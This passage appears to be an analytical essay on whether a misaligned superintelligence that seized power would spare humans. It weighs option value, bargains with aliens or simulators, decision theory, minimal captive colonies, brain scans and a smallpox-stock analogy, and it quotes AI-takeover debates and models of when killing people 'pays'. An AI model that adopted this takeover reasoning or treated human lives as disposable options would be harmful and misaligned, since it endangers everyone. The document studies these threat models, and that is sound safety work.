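For humans, the result depends on what else the AI could study. If it has a million other equally promising sources of insight, including other species, simulated worlds and minds of its own design, humanity is just one more species in the table. Suppose each source has a one in 100,000 chance of yielding a discovery within the year. Using the figures from the two-period example, the AI should spare humans only if the discovery is worth about 44 million times the gain from killing them. If humans are the only possible source, the discovery need only be worth about 2,000 times that gain.

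The Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* makes the economic point that an unlimited resource has to be cheap. For most scientific questions, a superintelligence would probably have an almost unlimited supply of leads. For questions about how evolved minds work, humans may be its only source, and the critics' point about promising leads then supports keeping us alive. But once the AI has kept some people, each additional person is worth very little to it, for the same reason that one more species is worth little to a drug company that already has a million.

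The species model assumes that the researcher knows what a cure is worth, whereas the AI would be guessing at the value of things it couldn't yet describe. It might also run many searches at once. A thousand separate searches like those in the table could make one more species worth up to $368,000 instead of $368. A drug company can estimate both the number of searches and their chance of success from its past tests. An AI would have no record of uses for conquered humans, but it could count how often other things it had thought useless later proved valuable.

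## Bargains with other AIs, human-aligned systems and aliens

An AI with no use for humans might still keep them alive to sell to someone who wants them. Most objections to keeping humans as workers or advisers would not apply, because a buyer who specifically wants humans would not care that the AI could design something better. The AI might also spare humans because other powers could punish it for killing its makers.

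Some of these bargains are causal trades between parties who can meet, communicate or affect each other. Others are acausal trades, in which the parties cannot interact and each acts on its prediction of what the other would do.

### Who might want humans alive

Suppose somebody had built an AI loyal to humans before the takeover, and a copy survived on a disconnected computer. It might offer to cooperate if the dominant AI spared people, or do whatever damage it could if the dominant AI killed them. The dominant AI couldn't rule this out on its first day in power, but it could search, and each year without any sign of such a system would make its existence less likely. The possibility is therefore a better reason to delay killing people for a short time than for a long time. Bargaining of this kind would also turn people into hostages, since the dominant AI might get the best terms by threatening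 them.

A rival AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to offer anything in exchange for their survival. It might want them as allies, but then the dominant AI would have a reason to kill them before the rival could recruit them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Developing a few days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can win one of them a much larger share of the total, so an AI with a serious competitor can't risk slowing down to be careful with the Earth. Even very intelligent AIs might fight. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that fighting is always wasteful in hindsight, but a strategy that risks a fight can still be the best one for an agent that doesn't know how things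 will turn out.

Aliens might be more interested in humans, but they are probably far away. In Robin Hanson and his colleagues' "grabby aliens" model, some civilisations expand very fast, and we see none because they are rare and their light hasn't reached us yet. We might meet them in hundreds of millions of years. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered the Earth.

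An AI that hoped to sell humans to aliens would therefore have to be very patient. Suppose the sale is 50 million years away. With the discount factor of 0.99 a year from the two-period example, even an enormous payment would be worth practically nothing today. The payment would keep at least half its value only if the AI discounted by no more than about 14 parts in a billion per year. A paperclip maximizer that didn't care when the paperclips appeared could be that patient.

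### Saved brains for sale

Soares is generally sceptical of such bargains, but he finds it plausible that the AI would sell brain scans of humans to aliens. The AI would keep the scans in case it met a civilisation willing to trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might then run the scans and give the people a small part of the aliens' territory to live in. Soares doesn't regard this as a bargain between humans and the AI, because the humans would have nothing to offer and would depend entirely on the aliens' compassion.

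He also doubts that anyone would pay for humans in particular. He asks why charitable aliens would spend their resources on humans rather than on any of the many alternatives, such as giant gold obelisks. The highest bidder might also be someone with unpleasant plans for human minds.

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, so it might accept quite little in exchange for sparing them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on unrelated goals such as preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. If aliens are at all similar, some of them could easily offer an AI enough to spare us.

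But neither point gives the AI enough reason to keep anyone alive. If aliens would accept scans of people, the AI could kill everyone and still sell the scans.

### Sparing one's makers as a signal

Other superintelligences that the AI meets in future might also treat living humans as evidence about its character. If the AI didn't know how strong another superintelligence was, it would want the other to expect peaceful dealings. If it had killed its makers, the other might take it for a ruthless maximizer and attack it or refuse to trade. Finding its makers alive and well might suggest that it could restrain itself, plan ahead and tolerate weaker agents. Some advocates call the policy of keeping one's makers alive "preserve progenitors". They argue that an AI which doesn't know what other AIs exist should adopt it as a precaution that takes few resources, since some alien AIs may be loyal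 to their own makers and hostile to any AI that killed its makers.

Whether an AI would find this persuasive depends partly on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between acts. Philosophers usually use Newcomb's problem to explain how decision theories differ. You can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

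- Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected results, holding fixed everything outside the agent's control. The money is already in the box or not, so it recommends taking both.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best expected results on the assumption that you perform it. People who take one box usually find the million, so it recommends taking one, provided that the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.
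- Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you. It also recommends taking one.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) defines causal and evidential decision theory roughly this way. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory.

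An AI that follows causal decision theory would decide whether to spare humans based on what doing so might cause. It would have a reason to keep them alive if alien visitors could see them and would treat the AI better as a result. It would have no such reason if it were sure that nobody would ever come, or once the visitors had left for good.

Evidential decision theory could favour either sparing humans or killing them. If AIs that spare their makers tend to survive contact with others, sparing humans would be evidence that the AI will do well. But killing them might be equally good evidence of that, if ruthless AIs tend to win. The AI would have no data on how other AIs had fared, so it could hardly tell which correlation was real.

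The case often said to be most promising for humans is an AI that uses functional decision theory, which would consider that its choice also settles what similar AIs elsewhere do with their makers. But a paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether a distant AI kills its makers. It would spare humans only if a general policy of sparing makers led to more paperclips, for example by preventing wars between AIs.

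Soares warns against assuming that agents of this kind are friendly to one another, let alone to us. His example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. A functional decision theorist playing against a rock with "cooperate" written on it will betray the rock, because the rock does the same thing whatever its opponent does. Humans who build an AI but can't tell whether it will help them in return are in the rock's position. Turchin's comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker therefore fails, because the driver in that story can tell whether the hitchhiker will pay.

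We can't assume that the AI that wins on Earth, or the aliens it meets, will use functional decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. He thinks it is plainly rational to take both, since you can see that this gets you $1,000 more, even though people who irrationally take one box usually end up richer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* adds that agents who use a theory of this sort won't necessarily acquire more resources than others, even if the theory maximises expected utility by its own standard.

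### Problems with the signal

AIs may have better ways to judge one another than by how they treated their makers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Advocates of preserving an AI's makers reply that an AI would take a risk by opening its mind to an unfamiliar AI, which might be far more capable and find weaknesses to exploit. The other AI could also show it a false mind, whereas anyone can observe living humans without access to an AI's mind.

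But the AI could fake happy humans too. It could force people to smile for the visitors, or kill everyone and make up the evidence later. If visitors expected this, they would ignore how the humans seemed to be doing, and the AI would gain nothing by treating the humans well. The best available answer is that an AI with real humans would have an incentive to invite inspectors and keep durable records. That helps only if the inspectors can tell a contented population from one the AI has altered to seem contented.

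Even if humans really are alive, their survival might be weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy, because keeping them alive takes so few resources. Suppose an AI values its neighbours' trust at 1,000 units of resources, and keeping humans alive uses one unit. An AI that plans to betray its neighbours will also give up that unit. If half of all AIs are treacherous and all AIs spare their makers, visitors who find living humans should still think there is a 50 per cent chance of treachery. A trustworthy AI could try to distinguish itself by giving up more, perhaps by leaving humans a whole galaxy. But a treacherous AI may want trust just as badly, so it isn't clear that the trustworthy one could give up more than the treacherous one would.

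However, failing to send a signal can damage a reputation even when sending it would prove little. Wearing a clean shirt to a job interview hardly shows that you are honest, but wearing a filthy one may lose you the job. Similarly, if nearly every AI kept its makers alive, one that had killed them would look alarming. If hardly any AI did so, nobody would expect living makers, and killing them would not harm an AI's reputation. Either custom could sustain itself, and a newly dominant AI would have no evidence about which one prevailed.

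Other AIs might also have more important things to discuss than the treatment of humans. Australia has objected to Japanese whaling and to the treatment of exported livestock in Indonesian slaughterhouses, but such disputes are a small part of its relations with either country. Human welfare could likewise be a minor issue in negotiations between superintelligences, and might matter only as far as it affected something else.

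### Tests inside simulations

Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal doesn't require the parties to meet. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people invent a strong friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do it. He asked how someone in 2007 could deter the rogue AI if they couldn't make the friendly one more likely.

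His answer was to promise that, in the good future, the friendly AI would simulate many rogue AIs and see how they treated the humans in their simulated worlds. Those that spared the humans would do better than those that killed them. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise could not be sure it wasn't in a simulation, so it might spare the Earth as a precaution.

*Non-technical Introduction to the AI Deterrence Problem* (2007), on Nelson's blog, compares the AI's position with the worry that you might be a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a mad scientist. Most people ignore this worry, and one good reason to do so is that they know of nobody with a motive to build the vat. The promise would remove that reason for the AI, because it would know who might be simulating it and why.

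In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson noted that the plan could fail if an AI destroyed the world before considering that it might be in a simulation, or if it did not reason by anything like the ordinary rules of probability. He later added that the first case could still be a partial success if the AI changed its mind and re-created a world for humans.

Critics on LessWrong objected that the rogue AI could modify itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. The friendly AI would see this when it simulated the rogue, and would then have nothing to gain by threatening it. The objection assumes that the simulations count as threats, and that an AI would give up the ability to understand threats. Later versions of the proposal mostly avoid the problem by offering the rogue AI a reward, which makes the arrangement more like a trade.

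Nick Bostrom discussed a related possibility in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". In a 2014 paper, he suggested that designers could give an AI a goal that superintelligences elsewhere could satisfy with few resources, so that they could bargain with it. He called this openness to distant influence "value porosity". Designers who didn't know how to specify human values might hope that some of these superintelligences would use their influence well. But the designers would have to add the goal before the takeover. Otherwise, superintelligences bargaining with an AI that wants only paperclips would have to offer it paperclips, which take far more resources to provide.

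Soares objects that an AI could tell when it had reached the real world. Reality has far more computing power than any simulation we could build, so the AI could, for example, solve problems whose answers are easy to check but take enormous computation to find. It would also see a complete explanation of how it came to exist. Turchin, by contrast, argues that most simulations are inside other simulations, and that an AI can't know how many levels are above it.

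The AI would also have to guess what the simulators wanted. Soares asks why they would reward it for being nice to humans rather than for being very good at its own goal, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Unless the AI has reason to think that simulators who reward kindness to humans are more common than the others, the possibilities roughly cancel out.

### Trade with worlds where alignment succeeded

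Matolcsi gives a misaligned AI a reason to spare humans. In a reply to Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he proposes that if humanity succeeds in aligning AI and colonises much of the universe, our descendants use a small part of their resources to simulate societies like ours that fail to align it. Whenever an AI took over in one of these simulations, the simulators would check whether it left the humans free and modified itself so that it would never harm them. If it did, they would give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, they would give it at most a computer to run on.

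An AI that takes over in reality then has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. By sparing humans it gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it isn't. If s is the chance that it is in a simulation of this kind, sparing them is worthwhile when

10·s > 1 − s

or when s is above 1 in 11, about 9 per cent.

Matolcsi regards this as much the same as acausal trade between the worlds where humanity succeeds and those where it fails. He and Soares often discuss it in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which chance events split the universe into branches and every outcome happens in some branch. Suppose that a fraction w of civilisations like ours succeed, and that each of these pays a total of T planets to such AIs. The AIs as a group gain from sparing their makers if

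w·T > 1 − w

If half of the civilisations succeed, each successful one needs to give up only a little more than one planet. If one in a billion succeeds, it must give up about a billion planets. That is still a small part of what it would own, since Soares estimates that one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe.

The number of simulations doesn't appear in this formula. To an AI that simply maximises expected paperclips, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi accepts this but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may reason less abstractly and respond only to a high chance of being in a simulation.

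He would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving humans alone, less a deduction for any people killed in the takeover. He would give two planets to an AI that kept only some humans alive, permanently and in freedom, or to one that killed everyone physically but ran their uploaded minds, provided that the copies were conscious in the same way. He thinks the AI could guess these preferences reasonably well, just as it had learned in training to predict what people would reward.

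The payment may have to be much larger than ten planets if sparing the Earth slows the AI down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Expanding aliens could raise the annual loss to as much as one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that the payment could cover even this loss.

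### The debate over who would pay

Soares doubts that humanity would succeed in enough branches to supply the resources for such a bargain. Being 20 per cent confident that humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may already be almost completely determined without our knowing which way. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, humanity would succeed in only about one branch in 4 × 10²², and the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the others with everything they had.

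Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that this is hard to reconcile with working to prevent a takeover. Small chance events determine who is born. If one researcher's career lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, a chance event a few decades ago must have changed the outcome in about that share of branches, vastly more than one in 4 × 10²². Soares agreed that success would be much easier to reach in branches that split from ours 50 years ago. But people in those branches would have no special connection to us and a huge number of other doomed populations to save.

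He also pointed out that others would be bargaining with the AI for the same planet. An AI in another branch that wanted staples might offer to make paperclips if the paperclip maximizer made staples in return. And civilisations that wanted to rescue us could simulate us themselves, without giving the AI anything in return.

Others questioned whether the successful humans would keep the promise once their own families were safe, since they might prefer to use the ten planets for something else. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep the vow if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his money. Another reply was that extra money matters less to people the more they have, because they run out of good ways to spend it. This may not be true of future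 people who want to create as many happy lives as possible.

The dominant AI might also run its own simulations, in which young AIs do well by killing humans. If it had been much more likely to win than humans were, it could easily run more of these simulations than our descendants could run of theirs. But an AI that values every planet equally would have no reason to give away ten planets to save one, so Matolcsi expects humans to outbid it.

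A misaligned AI might leave humans something without getting anything in return if it chose its policy as though it didn't yet know its own goals. A rule that every winner leaves a little for the losers would then look attractive, since the AI might turn out to have human values and lose. Some people hope AIs will reason this way, but a paperclip maximizer already knows what it wants, so it has no obvious reason to.

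After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew part of his case and accepted that AIs should take such offers if they can't tell simulated situations from real ones and their goals are typical of the AIs that the simulators imitate. But he thinks the scheme is just a more complicated way of selling humans to aliens. The simulators could reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another, instead of hiding and paying the AI two stars for giving its makers one. He thinks this version makes it easier to see that the result depends on what the buyers want, and he expects that result to be strange rather than nice.

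### Unknown buyers and known prices

Only some of these reasons give humans option value. If the AI doesn't know whether a buyer exists but may find out, it has a reason to wait. If it can already calculate whether a deal is worth making, it should accept or reject the deal now, because it would learn nothing by waiting.

To see how this works for an unknown buyer, take the two-period model with its earlier values for the gain from killing everyone (k = 1), the holding cost (c = 0.01) and the discount factor (d = 0.99). Let p now be the chance that a buyer turns up within the year, say 0.0005, and let V be the price for living humans, say 50. Then

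value of waiting = −0.01 + 0.99 × (0.0005 × 50 + 0.9995 × 1) ≈ 1.004

Waiting is worth more to the AI than killing everyone now, which is worth 1, so it should wait. With an offer of this size for keeping humans alive, it should wait whenever the chance of finding a trading partner is above about 1 in 2,400 a year.

The answer changes if the buyer would also accept brain scans. Suppose the AI can make and store them for free, and that they would sell for 40. If it scans everyone and kills them today, it gets 1 at once and keeps its chance of a sale, for a total of 1 + 0.99 × 0.0005 × 40, or about 1.02. This is better than waiting. If S is the price of the scans, the AI should keep humans alive only if

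d·p·(V − k − S) > c + (1 − d)·k

With these figures, S would have to be below about 8.6, so the buyer would have to pay nearly six times as much for living humans as for scans.

Now suppose the AI has worked out that sparing humans forever would earn it a reward worth 3 today, perhaps from simulators or other branches. The holding cost, incurred every year from now on, adds up to c/(1 − d), or 1, so the deal is worth 2. This is more than it would get by killing everyone, so it should commit immediately. Waiting a year to commit would get it only −0.01 + 0.99 × 2, or 1.97. If the reward were worth 1.5, the deal would be worth 0.5, and the AI should kill everyone at once.

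A deal that the AI could work out but hasn't yet falls somewhere in between. Questions about decision theory and simulations may be hard even for a superintelligence, and Matolcsi thinks the AI would be wise to settle them before launching probes it might not be able to control. That would give it a reason to leave humans alive, but only until it had its answers.

Under his own proposal, however, the AI can't wait. To earn the planets, it must commit to never harming humans, and it must do so before it becomes much more intelligent or investigates whether it is in a simulation. An AI that spared everyone for their option value would keep its freedom to kill them later and try to learn as much as possible in the meantime, so the simulators would refuse to give it the planets.

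## What the AI would need to keep

An AI could keep its options open without leaving eight billion people on Earth. It could keep a small surviving population in a space habitat, or kill everyone and keep frozen embryos, brain scans, or just genomes and an archive. Its best choice depends on how much it could later recover from each of these and what it would give up in the meantime.

Turchin estimates how many tons of material an AI would need to keep humans alive. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, but he assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person. Habitats for all of humanity would then weigh around 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much, so leaving people where they are ties up far more material than moving them. He still advises the AI to leave the planet alone, partly because its strong gravity makes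 it a worse place to mine than the asteroid belt. A small group of humans would need a base of several thousand tons at most. He thinks a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of information about humans.

This is roughly enough for everyone's genome. A human genome has about three billion letters, and each letter takes two bits to store. A person has two copies, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so the genomes of eight billion people would take up about 12 exabytes. Brain scans would take up far more, though nobody knows how much detail they would need. At a million gigabytes per person, scans of everyone would come to 8 million exabytes. If a milligram of storage held one exabyte, the storage for these scans would still weigh only 8 kilograms.

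| What the AI keeps | What it could recover | What it would lose | Technology it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on Earth | Everything | Nothing at first | Protection from its own industry | A planet, and slower expansion |
| Everyone, in habitats | All the people and much of their culture | The places and ecosystems they lived in | Mass transport, closed life support | 100 billion tons |
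| 5,000 people | Living humans and a small society | Most languages and institutions, many rare traits | Closed life support | 50,000–250,000 tons |
| Frozen embryos or tissue | New people with natural bodies | Memories and living culture | Artificial wombs, someone to raise the children | Some freezers |
| Brain scans | Perhaps particular people, with their memories | Bodies, and whatever the scan missed | Scanning and running whole brains | 8 kilograms of storage, plus the scanning |
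| Genomes and archives | New people, and the culture that somebody recorded | Everything that nobody recorded | Building living cells from data, artificial wombs | Milligrams of storage |

Fertility clinics already freeze embryos, but nobody has grown one to birth outside a human body, scanned a whole human brain in enough detail to emulate it, or revived a frozen brain. The bottom three rows therefore depend on technology the AI would have to develop.

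The two-period model gives a rough idea of how these compare. In its example, the AI gains 1 by killing everyone and has one chance in 1,000 of finding a use for humans worth 30 within the year. Suppose it can kill almost everyone, which gets it nearly the whole gain at once, and keep something from which it could recover a share f of the value of any use it finds. If this takes almost no resources to keep, the plan is worth about

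1 + d·p·f·V = 1 + 0.0297·f

Keeping a remnant population is worth 1.028 if it would preserve 95 per cent of the value, and keeping only records is worth 1.015 if they would preserve half. Sparing everyone for the year is worth 1.009, because the AI bears the full burden of keeping them alive and has to wait for its gain. The AI should prefer sparing everyone to keeping a remnant only if the remnant would preserve less than about 29 per cent of the value. The figures of 95 per cent and half are guesses, but an AI could accept the whole argument for option value and still have reason to kill nearly all of us.

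### A few thousand captives

The hostile reply to Miller and his co-authors' 2023 letter reaches much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Its author points out that people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them, and recommends putting a few thousand humans in an O'Neill cylinder, a large rotating space habitat. If they caused trouble, the AI could sedate them or turn off their life support.

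Published estimates of how many people a colony like this needs range from 22 to 44,000, mainly because researchers set different conditions. The figure of 22, which *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* cites, comes from a simulated Mars settlement that had to maintain a population of at least ten for 28 years, which is too short to test whether a population can survive for many generations. *HERITAGE* (2017) compares two estimates for long space voyages. The anthropologist John Moore thought 150 to 180 people would be enough for 200 years. Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 for a voyage of five generations, so that the travellers would have healthy children even after a disaster.

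Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the Minimal Crew*, simulated a voyage of 6,300 years in a ship with room for 500, including a disaster that struck 30 per cent of the crew. They first tried fixed rules, under which women had two children on average, between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years. They then allowed births from the age of 32 and adjusted the number of children to how full the ship was, with three per woman when there was room and none when there wasn't. Under rules of this kind, 98 people were enough for every voyage to succeed. With 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half of the voyages failed.

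In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) arrived at a similar number, 110, for a different reason. He compared the hours of work that a Mars colony would need with the hours its members could supply. Larger groups need less work per person because people can share things like a water system. An AI that ran the life support could ignore this limit, unless it wanted people who could survive without its help. *Mars Colonization* gives a more cautious figure from Impey, who thinks a colony off Earth needs at least 5,000 people to survive long term.

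A few thousand people are probably enough to keep the species going. An AI might need only a few dozen if it froze sperm and embryos from the people it killed and used them to prevent inbreeding. But keeping the species alive may not preserve everything the AI could later want.

### Reasons to keep more people

A small group leaves out many rare genes. If a gene variant makes up a share q of all copies of that gene, the chance that N randomly chosen people include it is

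1 − (1 − q)^(2N)

because each person carries two copies. For a variant that makes up one copy in 1,000, this is 18 per cent with 98 people and over 99.99 per cent with 5,000. Much rarer variants would usually be missing from both groups.

Small populations also lose genetic variety as some variants die out by chance. In the simplest model, the chance that two copies of a gene differ falls by 1/(2N) each generation in a population of N people. Marin and Beluffi's voyage would last roughly 175 generations if parents are about 36 on average when their children are born. Over that time, a population of 500 would lose about 16 per cent of its genetic diversity and one of 5,000 about 1.7 per cent. But the AI could store the missing genes in a freezer or a database, so rare genes are a weak reason to keep billions of people alive.

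Culture is harder to store. People speak about 7,000 languages, so a group of 5,000 couldn't include a native speaker of each unless many of them had grown up bilingual. Institutions such as stock exchanges, armies and national courts depend on large numbers of strangers. If the AI later wanted to know how a country would react to something new, a village-sized group would be a poor guide. Still, ten separate societies of a million people each would preserve a good deal of this variety, with only about one in 800 of the people now alive.

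The best reason for keeping everyone is that the AI might need to prove to aliens that it had spared a civilisation. Miller and his co-authors warn that aliens might be able to tell survivors from people the AI had re-created, perhaps because they had picked up our radio signals. They could also learn from those signals that there had once been billions of us, and an AI with 5,000 captives would then look as though it had killed its makers and kept some specimens. This reason applies only if the aliens would care how the AI had treated humans.

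### Killing people reversibly

Turchin asks an AI that must kill humanity to do so "in a reversible way", by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. It could reconstruct them later, when he expects matter and computing to be cheaper. He also asks it to kill painlessly, as late as possible, and to let a quantum random generator leave humanity a very small chance of survival, so that people would live on in a few branches of reality. (The last request would do nothing for an AI in a branch where everyone had died.)

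If the AI could carry out this request perfectly, Turchin's main reason for it to spare anyone, that it couldn't undo killing them, would no longer apply. Living people have no option value for an AI that can reliably re-create whatever it might want from them using few resources, even if the people who died would not have regarded the copies as themselves.

Miller and his co-authors ask the AI whether it is sure that it would lose more by preserving humans than by killing them and bringing them back. According to the hostile reply, they offer no calculation to show that it wouldn't. The comparison also has to include the chance that the AI would ever want humans back, because it loses something by preserving them whatever happens, but loses something by re-creating them only if it finds a use for them. In the example, the AI loses 0.02 by waiting a year, and the chance that it finds a use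 in that year is one in 1,000. For waiting to be worthwhile, the AI would have to lose more than 21 times as much by re-creating humans as it gains by killing everyone.

The AI may also be unsure whether re-creation would work. Let r be the chance that it would, and R what the AI would then give up to do it. If the AI has killed everyone and then finds a use worth V, its expected loss from having killed them is

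L = (1 − r)·V + r·R

In the two-period rule, L replaces V. The table below uses the example's figures and an assumed R of 0.5, half the gain from killing everyone.

| Chance that re-creation works | Smallest yearly chance of a discovery at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 50% | 1 in 700 |
| 90% | 1 in 120 |
| 99% | Waiting never pays |

Living people therefore keep some of their option value if the AI doubts that it could re-create them, but only substantial doubt would justify sparing everyone. If the chance of a discovery is 1 in 1,000, the AI should spare everyone only when it thinks re-creation has less than about a 30 per cent chance of working. Even then, it might do better to keep only a remnant population in case the records fail.

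The AI could reduce its doubt by testing. It could raise a child from a frozen embryo, or scan someone's brain, run the copy, and see whether the copy and the original behave alike. It would need living people for the comparison. Checking a reconstructed society would be harder, because there would be nothing to compare it with once the original society was gone. An AI that planned to rely on records would therefore have a reason to keep some people alive until it had finished these tests, though it would lose that reason if the tests went well.

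### The smallpox virus

Governments have had a similar argument about the virus that causes smallpox. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009) covers most of this history. Seventy-four laboratories reported in 1975 that they held samples of the virus, and by 1977 vaccination had stopped its natural spread. After a laboratory accident in Birmingham in 1978 infected two people, one of whom died, the World Health Organization (WHO) urged countries to destroy their samples or hand them over. From 1983 the only laboratories that officially held samples were one at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Siberia.

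WHO's advisers planned to make a record of the virus and then destroy it. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* quotes a 1986 committee as noting that scientists could copy the virus's genes into bacteria for future study. In 1990 a committee recommended sequencing the DNA of representative strains and destroying the virus by the end of 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox Virus Granted New Life*, scientists in both cities were going to heat the vials on New Year's Eve. They had mapped two strains by then, but the maps hadn't given them enough information, and the plan had caused an outcry. WHO's committees and its governing Assembly then postponed the decision for decades.

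| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | A committee recommends destruction by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee proposes June 1995, but WHO's Executive Board puts off discussing it |
| 1996 | The Assembly recommends June 1999, subject to another vote |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows research until the end of 2002 |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends the research indefinitely |
| 2011 | The Assembly repeats that the stocks should go, but sets no date |
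| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping them |

According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), 74 of the 79 countries that answered a 1998 survey wanted to destroy the smallpox virus. The following year, five of the expert committee's nine members favoured destroying it by June, two favoured destroying it eventually, and two wanted to keep it in case it yielded valuable scientific information. These last two were making an almost pure option value argument. All nine agreed to keep cloned DNA.

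The argument that prevailed was closer to insurance. In 1992 Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected and told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of the virus as a weapon. If secret stocks still existed, the world might need better drugs and vaccines, and researchers wanted live virus to develop them. Tucker credits the research that followed with a valuable collection of drugs and vaccines. The committee had recommended destruction before it could know of Alibek's claims, so this is a reasonable example of useful information arriving during a delay. But the Assembly didn't accept unknown future benefits as a sufficient reason for research, and required every project to offer a direct benefit to public health.

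Published genomes at first made it easier to argue for destroying the smallpox virus, since scientists could still study the sequences. In a 1999 report, the US National Academies advised that sequencing more strains might require delaying the destruction but not keeping the virus indefinitely. DNA synthesis then improved, and Tucker noted in 2009 that researchers had already built a bacterial genome more than three times as long as the smallpox genome, which has about 186,000 base pairs. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes how the creation of horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA drew attention to the possibility that someone could make smallpox the same way.

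Both sides thought that the possibility of synthesizing the virus supported them. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepts that destroying the stocks may have become pointless but recommends it anyway, partly because any new case would then have to be deliberate. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, wanted to keep them, because someone could re-create the virus and because research into how it alters the immune system might need it intact. In the two-period model, synthesis made the virus easier to re-create, which is a reason to destroy it. But synthesis also reduced the benefit of destroying it, because destroying the known samples no longer ensured that nobody would have the virus.

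In 2014 sixteen old vials turned up in another American facility. Six contained live virus, and one of the strains was new to science. Scientists sequenced all six and then destroyed them in front of WHO staff. Turchin asks an AI to do something close to this with humans. The official stocks still exist, and Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, explains that they would be infectious if thawed correctly. WHO (2026) reports on an inspection of the Atlanta laboratory that spring. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives 2029 as the latest date for the next review.

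An AI that treated humans the way governments treated the smallpox virus would kill everyone and keep some tissue samples. Governments argued about samples of the virus only after they had wiped it out everywhere else, and by Tucker's figures they kept 1,142 samples in two sets of freezers.

The comparison also fails in several ways. A frozen virus needs no food or company, and a tiny sample can grow into a large quantity. A virus's genome contains nearly everything about it, while a human genome contains no memories or languages. Nobody else would probably have a secret stock of humans, so better methods of re-creating humans would make killing them easier to undo without reducing what the AI gained by it. Much of the delay in destroying the smallpox stocks came from disagreement between governments, including pressure from the United States, which held one of the stocks, but a dominant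 AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

### How the survivors would live

The options the AI wants to keep include killing humans later, so it has to keep them within reach and stop them from building anything that could resist it. Humans might have some freedom within these limits, but the AI has no reason under this argument to let them leave.

People in small colonies might have especially little freedom. For Marin and Beluffi, 98 people are enough because their program counts the crew every year, sets when women may have children, and pairs people at random. A larger group could survive under looser rules, but the AI would still have a reason to limit births. Miller and his co-authors suggest that keeping people in a state no worse than their present one would take few resources. Their hostile critic replies that people would also expect to have as many children as they liked and to settle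 other worlds, so the resources needed would keep growing.

Turchin quotes a Reddit user who imagines AIs treating humans as we treat wildlife, livestock, working animals or pets. Wild animals are perhaps the best off, since people mostly leave them alone, but people kill them when they cause problems. The worst case the user could realistically imagine was an AI farming humans for brain tissue.

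If the AI doesn't know which human abilities will matter, it might have some reason to treat people gently and avoid damaging any of those abilities. Frightened or drugged people might also be useless for later experiments. Salotti estimates that half of the work in a colony of 110 people would go on social activities, including health care, raising children and culture. The AI would have to support these activities to the extent that the group's survival depended on them. But people can survive and reproduce while miserable. An AI that wanted to observe natural human behaviour might also decide not to cure their diseases, and one with plenty of people could harm some of them to see what happened and still have enough left.

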